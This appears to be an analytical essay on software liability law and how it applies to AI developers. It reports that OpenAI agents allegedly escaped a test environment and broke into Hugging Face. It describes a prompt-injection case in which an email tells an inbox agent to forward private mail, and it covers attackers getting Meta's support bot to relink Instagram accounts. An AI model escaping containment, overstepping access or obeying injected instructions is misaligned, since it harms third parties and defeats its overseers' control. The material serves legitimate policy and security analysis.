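Musser shows how a cap on damages, the seemingly obvious solution, can fail. One US proposal would have limited liability to 15% of a vendor's annual revenue. If the cap applies to each plaintiff separately, 425 large customers could together claim 6,375% of that revenue. If it applies to all of them together, the first to win in court may take the full amount. Musser suggests letting the vendor convert the lawsuits into a single class action, in which a judge divides a limited fund among all the victims. This seems workable, but it means that a liability law needs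 rules for limiting and dividing damages as well as Dempsey's standard.

Security testing and legal advice have fixed costs that are harder for small firms to bear, because large vendors can spread them over millions of customers. But using parameterised queries in a new program costs almost nothing, so the burden would fall mostly on small firms with old products to rewrite.

Open source raises the most serious objection to liability for Dempsey's easy flaws. Commercial products contain many components that volunteers publish for anyone to use and change. If volunteers could be sued for these flaws, many would stop publishing. Lewis summarises Lord's reply as saying that a vendor must answer for every defect in what it sells, including defects in components other people wrote. Lord accepts that some teams can't afford expensive tools, but he doesn't think that excuses vendors who use unmaintained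 components for years without telling customers what is in the product.

This puts the duty on a company that earns money from the component and can pay to fix or replace it. The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy took the same position, as quoted in Tidelift's *Software liability changes are coming. Are you ready*. But this approach doesn't help a hospital that downloads a free program directly, because there is no vendor in between. Lawfare's *Security by Design* series includes an argument that, for the sake of better security, open source shouldn't be completely exempt.

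### The law in December 2026

The United States has no general law that makes vendors liable for insecure software. In the 2023 strategy, the Biden administration promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop powerful vendors from fully disclaiming liability by contract, according to Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*. Musser was still discussing proposals in September 2025, and a year later Huard described security as voluntary for vendors. The government had more power as a customer. A 2021 order required its software suppliers to attest that they followed secure practices, with penalties for lying. In January 2026, the White House's budget office withdrew the government-wide attestation rules and let each agency decide whether to require attestations.

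The European Union has gone much further. Its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and it requires vendors to provide security updates. These duties apply in full from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

One part is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, a vendor that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a full notification within 72 hours, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The vendor must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

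Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to The Stack's *EU "GDPR-level" Cyber Resilience Act comes into force*. An expected fine, F, changes the vendor's test to P < sL + F. In the billing example, where the vendor bears only $1 million of the harm and prevention costs $2 million, an expected fine of $1.5 million would make prevention worthwhile for the vendor, though the clinics wouldn't receive any of that money.

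The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people harmed by defective products claim compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have yet to apply it. Software counts as a product, including cloud services and AI systems, and a victim doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless. A vulnerability can make a product defective. The vendor can't avoid liability through a licence disclaimer or because a criminal exploited the flaw, but a court may reduce the compensation if the victim negligently failed to install an update.

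The Directive treats open source much as Lord does. Volunteers who publish code outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a manufacturer that builds their code into a product is liable for its defects. Small software firms can also agree with a larger manufacturer that it won't try to recover its costs from them, though victims can still claim against the small firms directly.

The Directive's main limitation is the kind of harm it covers. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data such as deleted photos. They can't claim under the Directive merely because a thief copied their data. Companies can't claim under it at all, so the clinics in the billing example would get nothing for their lost revenue. Since most losses from software failures are financial, the Directive will probably raise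 s a lot for medical devices and very little for business software.

The same limit applies to AI. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer and remains liable for harm from the system's unexpected behaviour if the developer designed it to be capable of such behaviour. But ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand won't have to pay for money the agent loses, and that under JPMorgan's terms the customer bears such losses.

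A separate AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled some of the gaps, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. The AI Act sets duties for developers, which regulators enforce, but victims also need a right to compensation. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the debate now extends to harm an AI system causes during testing, before its developer has sold it to anyone.

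## Applying the argument to AI developers

Lord has said little in public about AI developers. His most direct remarks come from the April 2026 episode of the Chasing Entropy Podcast, and they are mostly about companies that install AI systems, not companies that build them. The host, Dave Lewis, described someone asking a company's internal AI assistant, "Who at the company doesn't like me?" The assistant reportedly searched personnel data and answered. According to the show notes, Lord used the story to illustrate how AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, become "permission amplifiers". A permission amplifier lets people obtain or combine information they couldn't reach alone.

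Even the phrase may not be Lord's, since Lewis uses it in his own article about the episode without crediting Lord. Most arguments about AI developers that resemble Lord's either come from other people or extend his reasoning in ways he hasn't endorsed.

### Who could have stopped the assistant?

The story is second-hand and leaves out the technical details, but it isn't hard to reconstruct how a typical workplace assistant would produce such an answer. A company first connects the assistant to email, chat and the personnel system, perhaps through a single account that can read everything, because that is the quickest way to make it useful. The employee who asked the question had no say in what the assistant could read. The company could have left the personnel system out, and the developer could have made that the default, so that an administrator had to connect each sensitive source deliberately.

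If the assistant looks up personnel records with its own account, the personnel system can't detect that the request comes from a junior employee who isn't allowed to open them. The developer can prevent this by making the assistant search with the access rights of whoever is asking. The company using the assistant then has to keep those rights accurate. A confidential folder mistakenly left open to everyone may do little harm for years because nobody knows it is there, but an assistant can find it in seconds.

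Even when access rights are correct, an assistant can cause harm by combining sources. An employee may be entitled to read hundreds of chat messages, a shared calendar and the minutes of old meetings, and an assistant might work out from these which colleagues avoid that employee. Access controls don't limit what someone can infer from the documents they are allowed to open. The developer can block some kinds of question, such as requests for judgements about named colleagues, and the company can keep its most sensitive data out of the assistant's reach, but neither measure will catch every combination. The employee could have prevented the harm in this example by not asking, but people don't necessarily expect a real answer to a question like that.

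Finally, the developer has to build a log that links each question to the records the assistant opened, and the company has to check the log to find out what happened.

So the company that installed the assistant had at least as much power to prevent this as the developer did. That makes Lord's argument harder to apply to AI developers than to software vendors, because an AI developer often can't see what its customers have connected to the model.

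According to the show notes, companies try to patch these gaps with soft instructions like "don't be evil". Such an instruction is just more text for the model to process. It makes a bad answer less likely but not impossible, and it is so vague that the model could treat the employee's question as a harmless request for help with office relationships. A permission check doesn't depend on interpretation, because the personnel system blocks access to the file however the employee words the request.

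Small failure rates also add up. If an instruction stops 99% of improper requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one past it.

### Three views of what AI developers owe

*Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a 2023 post by Lai and Spring for CISA, argues that AI is a type of software, so its makers owe customers the same duties as any other software vendor. AI products should be safe to use as delivered, their flaws should have CVE records, and their published component lists should include models and data. Lord was a colleague of Lai and Spring but did not co-write the post.

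Lai and Spring complain that AI engineers have skipped ordinary precautions, such as protecting programs that open model files from malicious code hidden in those files. They concede that some problems are specific to AI, such as inputs that make a car's software misread the road, but think these matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who can break in through a known flaw doesn't need to fool the model. That order of priorities was sensible in 2023, but it is less convincing for an agent that reads email from strangers, since an attacker can reach the model just by sending an email.

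The Future of Life Institute's *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024) accepts that AI is software but argues that CISA's principles miss some of its risks. The Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale dangers from technology, is worried about the theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A thief who copies the weights can remove the model's safeguards fairly easily, and the people harmed may never have bought anything from the developer. CISA's first principle, by contrast, is about the security of a vendor's customers.

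The Institute wants independent audits and licences before release, and strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. This is much tougher than Dempsey's proposal, which includes a safe harbour for hard-to-find flaws, and it isn't Lord's proposal either. Strict liability is attractive because a court wouldn't have to decide what a careful AI developer would have done when experts disagree. But the Institute would also apply it to systems that "facilitate" harm, so a developer might have to pay because a criminal misused a general-purpose tool.

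The Institute also proposes building AI systems that come with a mathematical proof that they meet a specification. This approach is promising for a rule such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", but it is much harder to apply to "this assistant never reveals anything it shouldn't", because someone must first define "shouldn't" precisely.

A third view is that security is a shared responsibility. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published in June 2026, divides the work among developers, deploying organisations, tool suppliers, the websites agents visit, and users. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, so its members benefit if others carry part of the burden. Still, the division makes sense for the personnel example, where only the company knows who should be able to read which files. The Forum wants guidance to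 match the parts of the system each party controls, similar to Zabierek and Lord's argument from capacity.

The weak point is that the Forum wants to give users the knowledge to manage the permissions they grant, noting that a failure does more damage when they have granted more. That sounds a lot like the hardening guide. The Forum acknowledges that some people approve requests without reading them, which may create an "illusion of oversight". If so, a developer that adds another approval box shifts responsibility to the user without making anyone much safer.

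### Why prompt injection has no parameterised query

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. The Forum gives the example of an agent that manages someone's inbox. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions for the agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the stranger. The owner of the inbox doesn't have to click on anything for the attack to work.

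This looks like SQL injection, but a similar fix isn't available, because a language model has no way to keep commands and data apart as a parameterised query does. It receives the owner's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next from all of them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that current models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Some developers train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions. This gives the model a strong tendency to do so, but an attacker can keep looking for wording that overcomes it.

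OpenAI's security chief and Perplexity, another company that sells AI agents, have both described prompt injection as a "frontier" problem without a firm solution, according to TidBITS's *Be Cautious with Agentic Web Browsers* (2025), which quotes The Verge.

So the demand to eliminate whole classes of defect works well against SQL injection but fails against prompt injection, at least for now. In *AI Security will be Bolted On*, Grossman (2026) objects more broadly that every field of cybersecurity has added its protections afterwards. He dislikes the assumption that someone must have cut corners whenever a flaw turns up later. He was writing on the blog of a security company, and such companies sell add-on protections. But he is right about prompt injection, because a developer can take every known precaution and still ship a model that attackers can fool.

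The developer still chooses how much damage a fooled model can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The inbox agent has all three, and removing any one stops the theft. The Forum suggests letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders, limiting which parts of the inbox it can open, or letting it write only to approved addresses. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, and a salesperson may have no use for an agent that can't read mail from new customers.

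Willison warns users that it is critically important that they understand the risk. That is good advice, but following it requires ordinary people to analyse how data flows through a product they didn't build. The white paper's reasoning about defaults suggests that the developer should instead block the dangerous combination until the user deliberately allows it, and explain the risk at that point. Lord has not proposed this; it extends the reasoning to AI agents.

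Some designs get closer to a parameterised query. The Forum describes one named CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a short program. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. If an address came from a stranger's email, a rule can stop the program from sending private files there, even if nothing recognises the email as an attack. The design limits what an attacker can make the system do, but someone has to write the rules, and a malicious email can still fool the model into producing a misleading summary.

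The basic duties that Lai and Spring describe therefore still apply to AI developers, even though the clean fix isn't available. A developer can't promise that its agent will never follow a stranger's instructions, but it can offer narrow permissions, keep logs, and require confirmation for the few actions that are hard to undo.

### Meta's assistant and the stolen Instagram accounts

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link new email addresses to the accounts. Meta had announced the assistant in March, according to *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026). An attacker first used a VPN, which hides where an internet connection comes from, to appear to be in the account owner's region, and then made the request. *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (Willison, 2026) reproduces one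 such request, which begins "Just link my new email address."

The system then sent password reset details to the attacker's own address. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected. The attacks began on 17 April, and Meta discovered them on 31 May, more than six weeks later. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reported that the hacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

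Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, contains the company's explanation. Meta writes that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributes the breach to a bug in a separate piece of code. That code should have checked that the address in the request matched the one on file. In outline, the missing check is very short:

```
if requested_email != email_on_file:
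    reject the request
```

Meta's explanation separates the AI from the ordinary software around it. If it is accurate, it makes the company look worse, because programmers have long known how to compare two addresses, while nobody knows how to build a model that can't be manipulated. Willison thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection, and he advises against giving a support bot the power to hand over an account in one step. On this evidence, Lai and Spring are right that much of AI security is still ordinary software security.

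The attackers could log in only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, which is the best argument for blaming users. (Tangermann implies that the new address also let attackers get past it, but Meta says explicitly in its letter that it didn't.) Anyone who had followed Lord's own advice on MFA would therefore have been safe. But few owners could have guessed that a chatbot would reset their password for a stranger. Meta could protect every account at once, and it did so by switching the assistant off on the day it discovered the attacks.

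If the argument from capacity applies anywhere in AI, it applies here, although Lord doesn't apply it himself. Meta built the assistant, connected it to the password system and ran it, so there was no customer in between to share the blame. Responsibility would have been harder to assign if a bank had licensed a model from an AI developer and connected it to the bank's own password resets. The bank would then have written the faulty code, and the developer's main duty would have been to warn the bank that attackers could get the model to do almost anything.

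### California's suit against OpenAI

In the Instagram case, human attackers tricked the AI system. An AI system can also do harm when nobody has attacked it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Lord developed his argument for flaws that attackers use. He argues that the vendor is in the best position to prevent the harm and already knows how. The first claim also applies to a model's own misbehaviour, because nobody outside OpenAI could have secured OpenAI's tests. The second applies only in part, because engineers know a good deal about isolating a dangerous program but have no standard method for building a capable agent that never breaks rules to finish its task. The Forum also treats attacks and misbehaviour as separate problems. Its guidance is about attacks, though the Forum adds that the same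 limits on an agent's access may help to prevent accidental harm.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, deliberately left out safeguards that its public models have, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

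One paragraph of the complaint is very close to Lord's position. The state's lawyers write that people who rely on internet-connected computers shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. But this is the state's argument, not Lord's, and it takes the idea of shifting the burden much further. Lord wants vendors to protect the people who use their products, while the people in the complaint may have no connection with OpenAI.

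California's suit against OpenAI uses state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers the community at large. It doesn't rely on product liability law, which would fit awkwardly because OpenAI hadn't released the experimental models and Hugging Face was a bystander. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up its profits from those practices. The penalties would affect OpenAI's incentives in the same way as the expected fine in the vendor's calculation, but they wouldn't compensate Hugging Face.

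A suit that Florida filed in June more directly tests whether a court will treat an AI model as a defective product. The suit includes claims of product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). But it is about harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, so it won't settle what duty a developer has to people who don't use its product.

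OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that California appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its argument that the problem is shared is a reasonable answer to the complaint that its models misbehave. If no lab can make its models follow instructions reliably, it is hard to call OpenAI careless for failing too.

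It is a poor answer to the complaint about containment, because a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable. The Forum, which OpenAI helped to found, lists isolated test environments and monitoring for unusual behaviour among "established" security practices. OpenAI could reply that engineers established those practices for programs that don't search for new ways out, whereas its agents found a previously unknown vulnerability on their way into Hugging Face. That would be a serious point if the escape had come as a surprise, but it is much weaker if the state can prove that OpenAI had weeks of warning signs and kept the tests running.
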